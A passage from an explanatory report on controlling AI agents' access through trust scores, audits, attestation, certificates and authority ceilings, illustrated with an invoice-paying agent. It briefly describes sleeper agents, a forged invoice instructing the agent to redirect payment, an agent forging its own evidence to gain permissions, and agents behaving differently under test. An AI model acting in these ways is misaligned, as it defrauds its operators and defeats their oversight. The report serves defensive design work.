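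If the agent passes a steady share $r$ of its checks, trust settles at a fixed point. On average, $a$ gains $r$ at each step and loses the fraction $1-\gamma$ of its value, and the two balance when $a = r/(1-\gamma)$. By the same reasoning, $b$ settles at $w(1-r)/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ cancels, which leaves

$$T = \frac{r}{r + w(1-r)}$$

With a reliability of 0.9 and a failure weight of 3, trust is $0.9/(0.9+0.3) = 0.75$. If reliability falls to 0.3, trust falls to about 0.13. The forgetting factor affects how fast trust reaches these values, but not the values themselves. Trust is always below the pass rate when $w$ is greater than 1, so a company shouldn't read 0.75 as a 75% chance that the next payment is right. Solving the formula for $r$ shows that, with $w = 3$, the invoice agent has to pass about 96.4% of its checks to hold a trust of 0.9.

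The controller then lets weakness in one layer pull down the layers that depend on it. For a layer with trust $T$ that depends on another layer with trust $T_k$, the effective trust is

$$\tilde T = T\,\bigl(1 - C\,(1 - T_k)\bigr)$$

where $C$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the dependence. If the agent's behaviour has a trust of 0.9, its epistemic trust is 0.3 and $C$ is 0.8, its effective behavioural trust is only about 0.40. A layer with several prerequisites has one such factor for each of them.

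Finally, the controller combines the five effective values into one composite, $\Phi$, using a type of average that gives low values much more influence than high ones. A layer's weight rises when failures in that layer have recently caused harm. If four effective values are 0.9 and one is 0.3, their ordinary average is 0.78, but $\Phi$ is 0.39 with equal weights and the setting from the simulation.

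An agent gets a capability, such as paying, only if $\Phi$ reaches the threshold for that capability and every layer the capability requires reaches its own threshold. The controller repeats this test at every step and revokes the token when the agent fails. If reading invoices needs 0.3 and paying needs 0.7, the agent with a $\Phi$ of 0.39 can keep reading but can't pay.

### The simulation, and a test on working agents

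Nipu and colleagues tested the scheme only in a numerical simulation, with no language model and no real tools. A simulated agent passed about 90% of its checks for 80 steps, then its epistemic reliability dropped to 0.30 while its behavioural reliability stayed at 0.93. Over 400 random runs, the controller revoked the high-risk capability an average of 3.1 steps after the drop (median 2). Trust settled within 0.007 of the formula's prediction on average, which confirms the derivation is right. The simulation doesn't show that such checks exist for a real agent, because it draws passes and failures at random from preset reliabilities.

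The speed of revocation may come partly from a strict threshold. Epistemic trust is around 0.75 when the trouble starts. After three steps, the update rule will have lowered it, on average, to only about 0.68, and reaching the revocation threshold of 0.55 would take about ten. The composite was therefore probably not far above 0.55 to begin with, since the dependence between layers lowers an honest agent's score too. An honest agent that close to the threshold could lose access after one or two unlucky failures. Nipu and colleagues report no rate of false revocations, so it's hard to judge how much the threshold contributes.

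Each step is one round of checks, so its length depends on how often the company runs them. If the company tests the invoice agent's accuracy once a day with an invoice whose correct handling it already knows, three steps take three days, during which the agent keeps making payments. The proof that a compromised agent loses its privileges also assumes that the checks give informative signals. If a forged invoice fools both the agent and the checker, the agent's privileges don't fall.

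There is somewhat better evidence for the general idea of a score that falls faster than it rises. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, tested one on groups of agents that write code together, using four agent frameworks and five language models. They mixed ordinary programming tasks with attack triggers in a ratio of five to one, and made some of the agents sleepers. Their system screens instructions between agents, has other agents vote on doubtful ones, and isolates an agent whose trust drops below 0.3. They compared this with a strict policy that isolates an agent at its first failed check:

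| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation at the first failure | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| Gradual trust score | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The strict policy stopped slightly more attacks but lost almost a fifth of the ordinary work. Without the trust history, the gradual system was weaker and raised more false alarms, so the history seems to add something beyond the voting.

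Gradual scoring keeps ordinary work going, but it also gives an attacker more time. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, one attack came as early as turn 7, but the system didn't isolate the agent until turn 69. The votes can still block individual instructions in the meantime. Li and colleagues also start every agent at full trust, whereas a new agent begins at the bottom in the Agentic Trust Framework and in mosiddi's rings. Their result supports gradual scoring for code that other agents can inspect before it does harm, but 62 turns is a long time to wait before isolating an agent that makes payments.

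### People or formulas

The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | What raises access | What lowers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Trust Framework | Time at a level, accuracy, audits, a clean incident record | A significant incident (for a Principal), a fallback when problems appear | Named people approve promotions; demotion of a Principal is automatic |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Compliant actions, completed tasks, valid identity | Violations, failures, anomalies, inactivity, compliance under 99% | Software, within thresholds the company sets; people handle serious cases |
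| Trust-Gated Capability Control | Passed checks in every layer | Failed checks, above all in a layer that others depend on | The formula, with thresholds the company sets |

Under Microsoft's calibration guide, an agent's score can rise by at most 50 points a day, a limit Microsoft lists among its measures against manipulation. The agent must spend at least seven days under observation before moving up a tier, but nobody has to approve the move. If the score falls below 500, the software restricts the agent to read-only access and a person must review it within 24 hours. Below 300, the software suspends all the agent's operations until somebody has investigated and re-registered it.

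For the invoice agent, there is a good case for automating demotions and leaving promotions to people. A program can cut access at any hour, and a mistaken cut usually just delays a payment. A promotion can wait until staff are at work, and a mistaken one may cost much more. The head of payments may also know things that no score includes, such as that almost all the bills in the agent's excellent month came from the same four suppliers.

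### Where the thresholds come from

None of these designs derives its thresholds from measured losses. The Cloud Security Alliance gives no calculation for its 95% and 99% thresholds. Microsoft's guide suggests three sets of thresholds, so that an agent needs 800 points to release software in a regulated industry, 700 in an ordinary company and 500 for internal tools. These reflect how much risk a company will accept, and a given score means the same thing about the agent in all three settings. Nipu and colleagues assume that whoever deploys the agent will set the thresholds. Microsoft's announcement mentions more than 9,500 tests, but software tests can show only that the toolkit computes what its designers intended, not that an agent with 700 points can safely handle money.

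A company could work out a threshold of its own. Suppose that a clerk's review costs $c$ per payment and catches every error, and that a wrong payment loses $L$ on average. Letting an agent with accuracy $r$ pay unattended is cheaper when

$$(1-r)\,L < c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs 2 dollars and a wrong payment loses 200, skipping the review saves money only if the agent is right more than 99% of the time. If a wrong payment loses 5,000 dollars, the agent must be right more than 99.96% of the time. The Agentic Trust Framework's threshold for a Principal would be about right for a small payment, such as the coffee-machine bill, but far too low for a large one, such as a new delivery van.

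The company also needs enough cases to know that the agent meets the threshold. If the agent makes about 300 payments without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's accuracy is at least 99%. It needs about 7,500 error-free payments to have the same confidence in 99.96% accuracy. Microsoft's toolkit could help collect these cases with its shadow mode, which checks each request against policy and returns a simulated result without carrying anything out. A finance department could run the agent this way beside its clerks for a month and count the disagreements, though somebody would still have to establish who was right.

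### One score for many tasks

The invoice agent could earn an excellent score on hundreds of small domestic bills and then receive its first foreign-currency invoice, from a supplier nobody has paid before. Its record contains almost no evidence about how well it would handle that payment. If its privileges depended on a single score, it would still be allowed to pay, because the score combines all its past tasks and the easy ones usually outnumber the hard ones.

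Splitting the score into components separates kinds of trustworthiness, but each component still mixes all of the agent's tasks together. Microsoft's toolkit can report compliance, task success, behaviour and identity separately, and Nipu and colleagues let a capability require a minimum score in a particular layer. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual's proposal with no standing as a standard, takes a similar approach for agents on the open internet. Its May version, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), gives an agent one score between 0 and 1 along with the separate dimensions behind it. An agent that earned an epistemic value of 0.9 on domestic bills would still have that value when it handled the foreign invoice.

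The more direct remedy is to keep a separate record for each class of action. Mission, a software vendor, describes its own design of this kind in *Trust Graduation Protocol*. Trust in one class of action doesn't carry over to another, and actions with outside effects stay behind an explicit gate. The invoice agent could have separate records for reading invoices, for drafting, for making small payments to known suppliers and for paying new ones.

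Keeping a separate record for each kind of payment makes each record grow more slowly. An agent that makes 100 small payments a month to known suppliers can produce 300 clean cases in a quarter, but if it meets only five new foreign suppliers a year, it would need 60 years to produce as many cases with them. Pooling the records would shorten the wait only by assuming that the agent's performance on domestic bills predicts its performance on foreign ones, which the company doesn't know. A clerk will therefore have to keep approving each rare and expensive payment, however high the agent's score on everything else.

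## How long does an audit result justify access?

Suppose an auditor tests the invoice agent in March, finds that it pays none of the forged test invoices, and signs a certificate that runs until the end of September. In June, the model supplier replaces the agent's model with a newer one. The certificate is still genuine and unexpired, but the auditor never tested the system that is now making payments. A gate that checks only the signature and the date will keep granting access for at least three more months.

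Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds an access scheme around this problem. In the scheme, evidence is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if the current situation still meets the conditions that the evidence depends on. An item of evidence $e$ can support access at time $t$ only if both hold:

$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)$$

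The state $X_t$ includes the agent's model, prompts, tools and memory, as well as the services it relies on, conditions in the outside world and the people who supervise it. An audit can therefore stop applying even when nobody has changed the agent. Shajari's main example is a trading agent that evaluators tested in calm markets. After a severe market disruption, the test results are still valid, but they no longer apply to current conditions.

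The same could happen to the invoice agent if the auditor tested it only on domestic invoices in dollars and the company then opened a branch in Poland. The agent's model, prompt and tools would be the same, but the audit would not have tested how well it reads invoices in zloty. The company would therefore have no evidence for letting the agent pay these invoices unsupervised, though the agent might still handle them safely.

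An expiry date is still useful as a backstop against changes that nobody notices. If such changes occur at random, once a year on average, the chance that an audit has stopped applying after $t$ years is $1-e^{-t}$. That is about 8% after 30 days, 22% after 90 days and 63% after a year. A company rarely knows the true rate, but it can set earlier expiry dates for agents whose surroundings change often.

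### From a change to a loss of access

In Shajari's scheme, a change may make some evidence inapplicable, and a claim about the agent may then lose its support. The company's policy determines how much the agent may do given the claims that still have support. The result is the agent's effective authority, which always stays within a ceiling that the company sets separately.

In a sample configuration for the trading agent, an evaluation labelled E-17 supports two claims, one about the agent's model and one about its trading strategy. E-17 applies only while the market is no worse than "elevated", the model is version M1 and the market data is at most 30 seconds old. If somebody installs version M2, E-17 remains valid but stops applying, and the claim about the model loses its support unless other evidence covers M2.

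Autonomous live trading requires nine supported claims, which cover the model, the strategy, the market data, the risk controls, the broker, the monitoring, the integrity of the agent's instructions, its adherence to policy and its use of tools. If any one of them loses its support, the combined claim that the agent can trade safely on its own is no longer supported. Under the sample policy, the agent may then only propose orders of up to 1,000 dollars, and a person has to approve them.

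If the company already has an evaluation of M2, the claim is still supported and the agent's access stays the same. Some other changes restrict access regardless of what the audits found. For example, the policy blocks new orders when an exchange halts trading.

The scheme can also withdraw part of an agent's authority, because it handles permitted actions, amounts, approval requirements and several other limits separately. For the invoice agent, the zloty invoices would undermine only the claim that it reads amounts correctly on foreign invoices. The company could let the agent keep paying domestic bills under 500 dollars but only draft foreign payments for a clerk. The Finance_Approved label in Entra can't support this distinction, because it doesn't record what the approval was based on.

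This works only if the auditor records the right conditions. If the auditor doesn't record that the test invoices were all in dollars, the first invoice in zloty won't trigger a new audit. Shajari acknowledges that the scheme relies on declared dependencies and offers no general way to discover missing ones. But if the auditor listed every conceivable condition, the company would have to repeat the audit after trivial changes.

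Agents that learn are the hardest case, because their prompts, memory or learned skills may change every day. Shajari suggests three responses, which a company can combine:

- reduce the agent to a sandbox, to recommendations or to approved actions until somebody has tested it again
- keep only the parts of its authority whose evidence still applies
- keep all of its authority if the original evidence explicitly covers this kind of change

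The last option seems the most practical for an invoice agent that remembers how each supplier lays out its bills. Retesting the agent every time it remembers an invoice would cost more than having a clerk process the invoices. Instead, the auditor could test the agent with an empty memory and with several full ones, then record that the result still holds when the agent adds to its supplier notes, but not when it gets new tools.

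### An order approved under version 41

Even if the company reduces an agent's authority promptly, actions it approved earlier may still be waiting to be carried out. Shajari gives the example of an approved trading order waiting in a queue. Each agent's effective authority has a version number, called an authority epoch, and the order carries the epoch from when it was approved, 41. While the order waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the current epoch becomes 42.

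A program that treats every order in the queue as approved would submit this one under a limit that no longer applies. In Shajari's design, the enforcement point compares the two numbers just before the order takes effect and rejects the order. It may go ahead only if it passes a complete new check under version 42. In this example, the unchanged policy produced a lower limit because the evidence changed.

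The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that catalogues common security flaws, has described a similar failure. As Shajari recounts it, a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase still goes through using the old token.

Suppose 60 of the invoice agent's approved payments are waiting for the overnight bank run when the company lowers the agent's limit from 500 to 200 dollars. The enforcement point rejects all 60, even the 180-dollar payment to the coffee-machine firm, which is within the new limit. When the payments are checked again under that limit, the 180-dollar payment passes and a 490-dollar one goes to a clerk.

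The version number advances only when the agent's effective authority changes, so a new evaluation that leaves the agent's limits unchanged doesn't trigger new checks on the queued payments. But the prototype keeps a single number for everything the agent may do. If the company withdrew the agent's access to one shared mailbox, the number would advance and all 60 payments would need a fresh check. Shajari mentions separate numbers for separate tasks or resources as a possible extension.

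A single version number also doesn't reflect the withdrawal of an individual approval. Say a clerk approves a 2,000-dollar payment, then learns that the supplier's bank details look suspicious and withdraws the approval. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so its version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second, optional number that advances when the basis for an individual approval changes, but the prototype doesn't include it.

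The comparison can prevent more when it happens closer to the bank's acceptance of the payment. If the company compares versions when the agent submits a payment, the approval can go stale while the payment is in the queue. Comparing them again immediately before the call to the bank leaves a much shorter gap, but the version can still change before the bank accepts the payment. To close that gap, the comparison and the payment must be one indivisible step, which requires the bank's cooperation unless the company controls the ledger itself. Once an outside bank has irrevocably accepted a payment, a new version number can't undo it.

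### What the trading tests exercised

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading program, and ran it against a simulated broker. The tests covered six situations:

| What the test changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The type of request | A permitted share order went through; the prototype refused an options order and a type of trade that nobody had declared |
| The agent's model | The agent's authority shrank |
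| Market conditions, from familiar to unfamiliar and back | The order limit fell from 10,000 to 1,000 dollars, and the agent lost live trading and could only propose orders; its authority returned with the familiar conditions |
| The policy, with the same evidence | A cautious policy set a limit of 1,000 dollars without live trading; a tolerant one set 5,000 dollars with live trading |
| The colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed, and an earlier approval still worked |
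| The authority version, from 1 to 2, after an approval | The prototype rejected the old approval, and the broker received no order |

The most relevant test compared two policies using the same evidence, which no longer supported autonomous trading. One policy ended live trading, and the other allowed it to continue with a lower limit. An audit result therefore can't by itself determine what an agent may do, and two companies with the same report can reasonably reach different decisions.

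In the last test, the old approval went straight to the prototype's own gateway without a queue, so the example with versions 41 and 42 remains hypothetical. The test also didn't include an outside broker that might accept an order while the version was changing.

The tests show that the prototype follows its specification. Shajari designed the scheme, the prototype and the tests, has pending patent applications in the area, and states that the results are not independent validation. The tests also fed each change directly to the prototype, so they don't measure how often a real monitoring system would miss a change or how long it would take to detect one.

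That delay probably matters far more than the computation time. In a separate benchmark, which used a security-operations configuration instead of the trading one, recalculating an agent's authority took an average of 3.6 microseconds, excluding networks, databases and evidence gathering. If the model supplier announces its June replacement in an email that nobody opens for three days, the invoice agent keeps its full authority until then, and every version number still matches.

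The most important missing experiment is a comparison between tracing access back to evidence and a simpler system. In the simpler system, a company could write its own list of which changes revoke which permissions, issue short-lived approvals and check versions before each payment. Shajari considers this the fair comparison and concedes that nobody has made it yet. Tracing access back to evidence might catch changes that a hand-written list misses, or it might just move the same work into the list of conditions.

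Shajari also identifies a gap in the two conditions. Evidence can be genuine, current and gathered in the right circumstances but still be a poor guide to how the agent will act, because an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each. Closing this gap would require a third condition, representativeness, which the scheme doesn't model.

### Matching the audit to the running software

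The company needs attestation to check that the program requesting a payment in June is the version 12 that the auditor tested. RFC 9334, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a general architecture for attestation.

In that architecture, the machine that runs the agent is the attester. It measures its own software and signs the measurements, usually with a key held in protected hardware. A verifier compares the measurements with reference values and reports the result to the relying party, which decides whether to grant access. For the invoice agent, the relying party would be the decision point in front of the payment system.

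A measurement is typically a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. If even one character of the file changes, so does the hash. During the audit, the auditor would record the hashes of the agent's program, prompt, tool descriptions and settings. When the agent later tries to make a payment, the verifier can ask the machine running it for a signed answer containing the current hashes and a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. If the hashes match those the auditor recorded, the company knows that the measured components are the ones the auditor tested. In Shajari's terms, this helps to show that the audit is still applicable.

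A hash that matches the audited version can't show that the agent behaves well. The same software may handle one invoice correctly and the next wrongly, because the text differs or the model's output varies from run to run. If the auditor overlooked a flaw, a matching hash means the flaw is still there.

Attestation also covers only what the machine can measure. Many companies use a model that runs on a supplier's servers, so their own machines can hash the model's name but not the model itself. If the supplier replaced the model and kept the name, every hash would still match. The company would need the supplier to attest its servers or at least announce each replacement. Attestation also misses changes to the agent's memory unless the company includes the memory in the measurements, and then the hash changes whenever the agent saves something new to it.

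Requiring the prompt's hash to match exactly can be too strict. If a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, the hash no longer matches, although the agent probably behaves as before. The attestation can show only that the prompt changed, so somebody has to decide whether the change is big enough to require another audit.

### Certificates for others to rely on

A company can keep track of its own audits, but outsiders such as banks, customers and regulators need something they can check. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate that states how independently an agent may operate. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role, from operator, who directs all the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off. The invoice agent would be at the approver level, since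 it handles small payments alone and asks a person about large ones.

To obtain a certificate, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It runs its own private tests and issues the certificate if the agent passes. The certificate covers one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, in one operating environment. A bank can use it to learn how much the agent involves its user, but not whether the agent's payments are right.

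In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a certificate that works as a licence for a single deployment. An assessment covers the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, the means of shutting it down and its intended use, all for a given country and sector. The system receives scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control and auditability. In high-risk uses, every score must reach its threshold.

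Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires a score at or above the threshold for approval. Read literally, this means more dangerous systems would pass more easily, so the scale presumably has to be reversed.

The two proposals differ in what ends a certificate and in how anyone finds out:

| | Autonomy certificate | Deployment authorisation |
|---|---|---|
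| Scope | The highest level of autonomy, for one configuration and environment | Permission to operate, for one deployment, use and jurisdiction |
| Ends when | The technical specifications or the environment change enough to alter how the agent interacts with its user | It expires, a serious incident occurs, the evidence turns out to be wrong or incomplete, the system changes beyond its approved scope, or a regulator changes the thresholds |
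| After a change | The developer repeats the application, perhaps faster for a minor update | The certificate can be suspended or revoked |
| How others learn of it | No procedure | Public logs and a query interface |

Saparning's grounds for revocation cover more of the ways an audit can stop justifying access. The evidence may turn out to be wrong, or the system may change, which makes the evidence inapplicable. The threshold may also change, and evidence that is still valid and applicable may then no longer be sufficient.

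Feng and colleagues focus on whether a certificate still applies after the agent changes. In their example, an agent gains a tool that can alter a database, which creates more occasions to ask for the user's approval. They store the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other agents and developers can read it, but don't describe an expiry date or a way to revoke it. If the invoice agent's developer adds such a tool and doesn't apply for renewal, a bank that reads the metadata will find the old certificate. The developer may be the only party that knows about the change, and renewal takes time and money. A bank could protect itself by asking for an attestation of the agent's current configuration and comparing it with the one named in the certificate.

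In Saparning's design, the issuer publishes each revocation in a transparency log, a public record in which any later change can be detected. This makes a revocation hard to hide, but the bank still has to check the log to learn of it. If the bank checks every midnight rather than before each payment, and the issuer revokes the certificate at 10:05, the agent can keep working with the bank for almost 14 hours. Saparning writes that a system which drifts out of compliance "automatically" becomes non-operational. This can happen only if someone detects the drift and the systems that grant access check the certificate, and the paper reports no trial of either.

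Each of Saparning's certificates also contains a hash of the audit file, which includes the test results and the description of the deployment. A bank can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the file since the decision. The hash can't replace attestation, because the bank needs measurements from the machine that runs the invoice agent to find out whether the agent still matches the description.

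An out-of-date certificate does more harm if it limits a platform's right to refuse the agent that holds it. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study whether online platforms should have to admit agents that act for account holders. In the arrangement they favour, a platform can't turn away a certified agent merely for being automated, but it may refuse one that is uncertified or breaks the requirements. The requirements include the user's authorisation, the ability to revoke it, and limits on traffic and data use.

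Under this arrangement, a supplier's customer portal would have to let the invoice agent in to fetch bills while its certificate was valid. An ordinary gate can turn away a suspect agent even if its certificate is valid. The portal would need grounds for refusal, so it would depend on prompt notice of any change that ended the agent's compliance. Zhang and Xu support their case with an economic model and illustrative simulations, which they don't present as estimates of any real dispute.

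### Auditing a developer and auditing an agent

Some audits examine the company that develops a model rather than any agent built on it. Illinois's SB 315, for example, concerns audits of AI developers. Such an audit might cover whether the developer tests its models before release, protects them from theft and responds properly to incidents.

A developer audit establishes little about a particular agent. Of the nine claims behind the trading agent's live access, it could contribute to the one about the model, if it examined the version in use. It has little bearing on the other eight, which concern the data the agent receives, its strategy, the controls around it and how it uses its tools. The company that deploys the agent decides most of these things, often after the developer's auditor has finished.

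Saparning makes a similar point about management-standard certificates, which show that an organisation followed the right procedures but not that a particular system is allowed to run in a particular place. One developer's model may power an invoice agent, a hospital's booking agent and thousands of others. The developer's audit result is the same for all of them, so a gate that relies on it treats a well-built agent the same as a hastily built one with full access to a bank account.

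A developer audit is more useful for gating access when the result is bad. If an auditor finds that the developer skipped its safety tests for the model behind the invoice agent, the company has a reason to return the agent to drafting until the company has run its own tests. A good result gives no comparable reason to let the agent make payments. The company should therefore record the two audits separately, each with its subject, version, date and conditions, because if the approval register has only one "audited" field, someone will eventually enter the developer's certificate there.

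## How does a compliance gate fit with what the agent was authorised to do?

Suppose an auditor tests the invoice agent on reading invoices, drafting payments, making payments and exporting supplier records to an outside spreadsheet, and it does all four well. The company has never authorised it to export anything, so it still isn't allowed to. An audit is evidence of how well an agent does something, but permission to do it has to come from the person or body the agent acts for.

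### The authority ceiling

The most an agent may ever do is its authority ceiling. What it may do right now is its effective authority. If $C$ is the set of actions in the ceiling and $S$ is the set of actions for which the agent currently has a passing audit, its effective authority is

$$E = C \cap S$$

For the invoice agent, $C$ is {read, draft, pay} and $S$ is {read, draft, pay, export}, so $E$ is {read, draft, pay}. Export is excluded because it appears only in $S$. If the audit of payments lapses, $S$ shrinks to {read, draft, export} and $E$ to {read, draft}. The agent keeps reading and drafting, and a clerk makes the payments. A new audit of payments would restore "pay" to $E$ because it is still in $C$, but no audit would add "export", which is not in $C$.

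Real permissions also have amounts, recipients and approval requirements attached. Shajari therefore states the rule as $A_{\text{eff}} \preceq A$, which means effective authority $A_{\text{eff}}$ is no more permissive than the ceiling $A$ in any respect. If the ceiling allows payments under 500 dollars and the auditor tested the agent on payments up to 2,000, the limit is still 500.

Some changes expand an agent's authority in one way and reduce it in another. Suppose the company replaces "up to 500 dollars, domestic suppliers" with "up to 200 dollars, any supplier". The agent can no longer make domestic payments above 200 dollars, but it can now make small foreign ones. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cautiously treats any change other than a pure reduction as an increase, which requires evidence. That seems right here, because even small foreign payments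 are new.

In the same paper, only a fresh grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Evidence of competence gathered while the agent is running cannot, because a gate that depends on evidence stops being a security control once the agent can manufacture the evidence. Suppose the invoice agent earns the right to pay by having its drafts accepted, and it can edit the file that records accepted drafts. It could then promote itself from drafting to paying, but it still couldn't export, because export is outside the ceiling.

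How many permissions an agent can gain this way depends on what evidence it can produce with the permissions it already has. If permission to make payments requires a report from an outside auditor, an agent that can only read and draft can't gain it alone. A company estimating the worst case should count the permissions the agent has today and any it could eventually gain with its own evidence.

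Some trust-score designs can break the containment rule. In mosiddi's account of Microsoft's toolkit, the agents with the highest scores can change the policies. If the ceiling is one of those policies, an agent with a good record can raise its own ceiling. A company using this scheme would have to keep the ceiling somewhere no agent can write to.

Shajari also explains why agents need more explicit limits than employees do. An employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances or could end their career. Organisations have long relied on this restraint without writing it down, and they can't assume that an agent will show it.

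### Two meanings of "authorisation boundary"

People who build and test agents usually use "authorisation boundary" to mean the limit of what somebody has permitted an agent to do. An August 2026 post by OpenAI uses the term this way for an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden flag. They had live internet access so that they could download tools, but the authorisation boundary was the simulated networks, even though the agents could reach the rest of the internet.

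According to NIST's *system boundary* glossary entry, the term in US federal security practice refers to the full set of components that an authorising official is to approve for operation, excluding connected systems that have their own approvals. A draft NIST glossary, preserved in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix B*, defines the authorisation to operate as a senior official's decision to let the system run and to explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security controls.

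An action can be inside one boundary and outside the other. If a federal agency ran the invoice agent, the possibilities would look like this:

| | Inside the approved system | Outside the approved system |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted to the agent | Reading invoices in the agency's mailbox | Using a commercial translation service that a manager has allowed |
| Not permitted to the agent | Exporting records from the agency's supplier database | Posting those records on a public website |

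The awkward case is when a Polish invoice arrives and the agent sends it to the translation service with the supplier's bank details in it. The manager has permitted this, but the official who approved the system never accepted the risk of sending bank details there. The service may have its own approval, but that doesn't cover the agency's decision to send it invoices. The call doesn't automatically cancel the agency's approval, but that approval doesn't cover the call either. Before the agent makes such calls regularly, somebody has to assess and document the connection.

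Knox Systems' *What Is a FedRAMP Authorization Boundary?*, a vendor's guide to the US programme for approving cloud services, warns that too wide a boundary adds documentation, testing and monitoring. If the boundary is too narrow, independent testers may find that it doesn't match the running system, and someone then has to fix the mismatch.

An agent picks its tools as it goes, so the enforcement point has to include the list of approved outside connections and block any destination not on that list. A gate that checks only whether the agent has an authorisation to operate would let it send data anywhere it can connect to.

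### Acting for a user, or through another agent

When a clerk asks the invoice agent to make a payment, the clerk's rights and the agent's both matter. The safe rule is to allow only what appears in both. If $U$ is what the clerk may do, the agent's authority for this request is

$$E_U = U \cap C \cap S$$

An agent acting for a user may do only what both of them are authorised to do. A junior clerk who may only read and draft can't use the agent to pay a bill. A finance director who may export records can't use the agent to export them if the agent itself isn't authorised to. Entra's on-behalf-of flow enforces only part of this rule, because it checks the user's status but not the agent's.

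The same reasoning applies when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the invoice agent's payments audit has lapsed, and it passes 40 bills to a subagent with a current approval to pay. If only the subagent's status counts, all 40 payments go through despite the lapse. The subagent should therefore get no more authority than the invoice agent has at that moment, and no more than its own ceiling and status allow. Authority then cannot grow as it passes along a chain of agents. If the invoice agent's approval lapses after the twentieth payment, the subagent should lose the right to make the other 20. To enforce this, the decision point needs a reliable record of who delegated to whom, but Kurtz and Krawiecka found that such chains seldom provide one.

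Information also comes back from the subagent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a bank that separates its advisers from its traders to keep confidential deal information off the trading floor. An agent on the advisory side reads data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. The trading agent's answer may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the deal data. Neither agent alone has broken a rule, so a gate that examines each one separately will pass both.

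They recommend adding at least two facts to the delegating agent's record: the highest sensitivity of the data its subagent touched, and any information barriers that applied. They leave open whether a subagent's violations should count against the delegating agent. If they don't count, the invoice agent could keep a clean record by delegating all its doubtful payments, but if they count in full, it could lose access because of another team's faulty software.

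### The confused deputy

Even an agent in good standing, acting within its ceiling, can use its authority for the wrong person. The classic example happened about fifty years ago at a company that sold computer time, and Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Users of the company's compiler, a program that translates source code for the computer, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

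According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. The company added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy also points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler the licence. An audit could become outdated in the same way. If an auditor tested the invoice agent when it could only draft payments, the audit doesn't cover what the agent does once it can make them.

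The invoice agent becomes a confused deputy if a forged invoice contains a line telling it to send the money to a new account. The forger, who can't use the payment system directly, uses it through the agent. The gate allows the payment if the agent's approval is current, its risk score is low and the sum is under 500 dollars. Restricting the agent to rights that a user also holds doesn't help, because nobody looks up the forger's rights. A similar problem can arise with servers that connect agents to tools. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977*, a security vendor's blog post, quotes a warning from the software company Red Hat that such a server should act with the permission of the user who made the request, but that whether it does depends on the implementation.

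Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not have caused the damage. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of when a program is free of confused deputy attacks.

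The purchasing department could issue the invoice agent a capability with each order, naming the supplier's account and the maximum amount. The agent could pay only by presenting one of these capabilities. A forged instruction might then make it pay a genuine order early, but could not make it pay a stranger. Bills without an order, such as an emergency plumber's, would go to a clerk.

### Permitted steps that add up to a breach

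A gate that checks one request at a time will also miss a breach spread over several requests, such as ten 490-dollar payments to one supplier. Kaptein and colleagues propose to judge each action in the light of what came before it. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is the path (the steps it has taken so far), $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy $j$. An ordinary permission is the special case that considers only who the agent is and what type of action it proposes.

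The decision point can catch the split payments by keeping a running total for each supplier, without rereading the whole path every time. If the company's daily limit for unattended payments to one supplier is 500 dollars, and an agent has already paid 490, a second payment of 490 would bring the day's total to 980. The policy then returns 1 and the system stops the second payment. If two agents pay the same supplier, the total has to be in the shared record, since each agent's own path would show only 490.

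Other policies return values in between. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, when the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy divides the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has accessed by the highest possible level. On a scale from 0 to 5, an agent that has read only a coffee-machine bill at level 1 scores 0.2 when it emails a supplier. If it has also opened a payroll file at level 4, the same email scores 0.8, even if it contains nothing from the file.

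To combine the policies, they calculate

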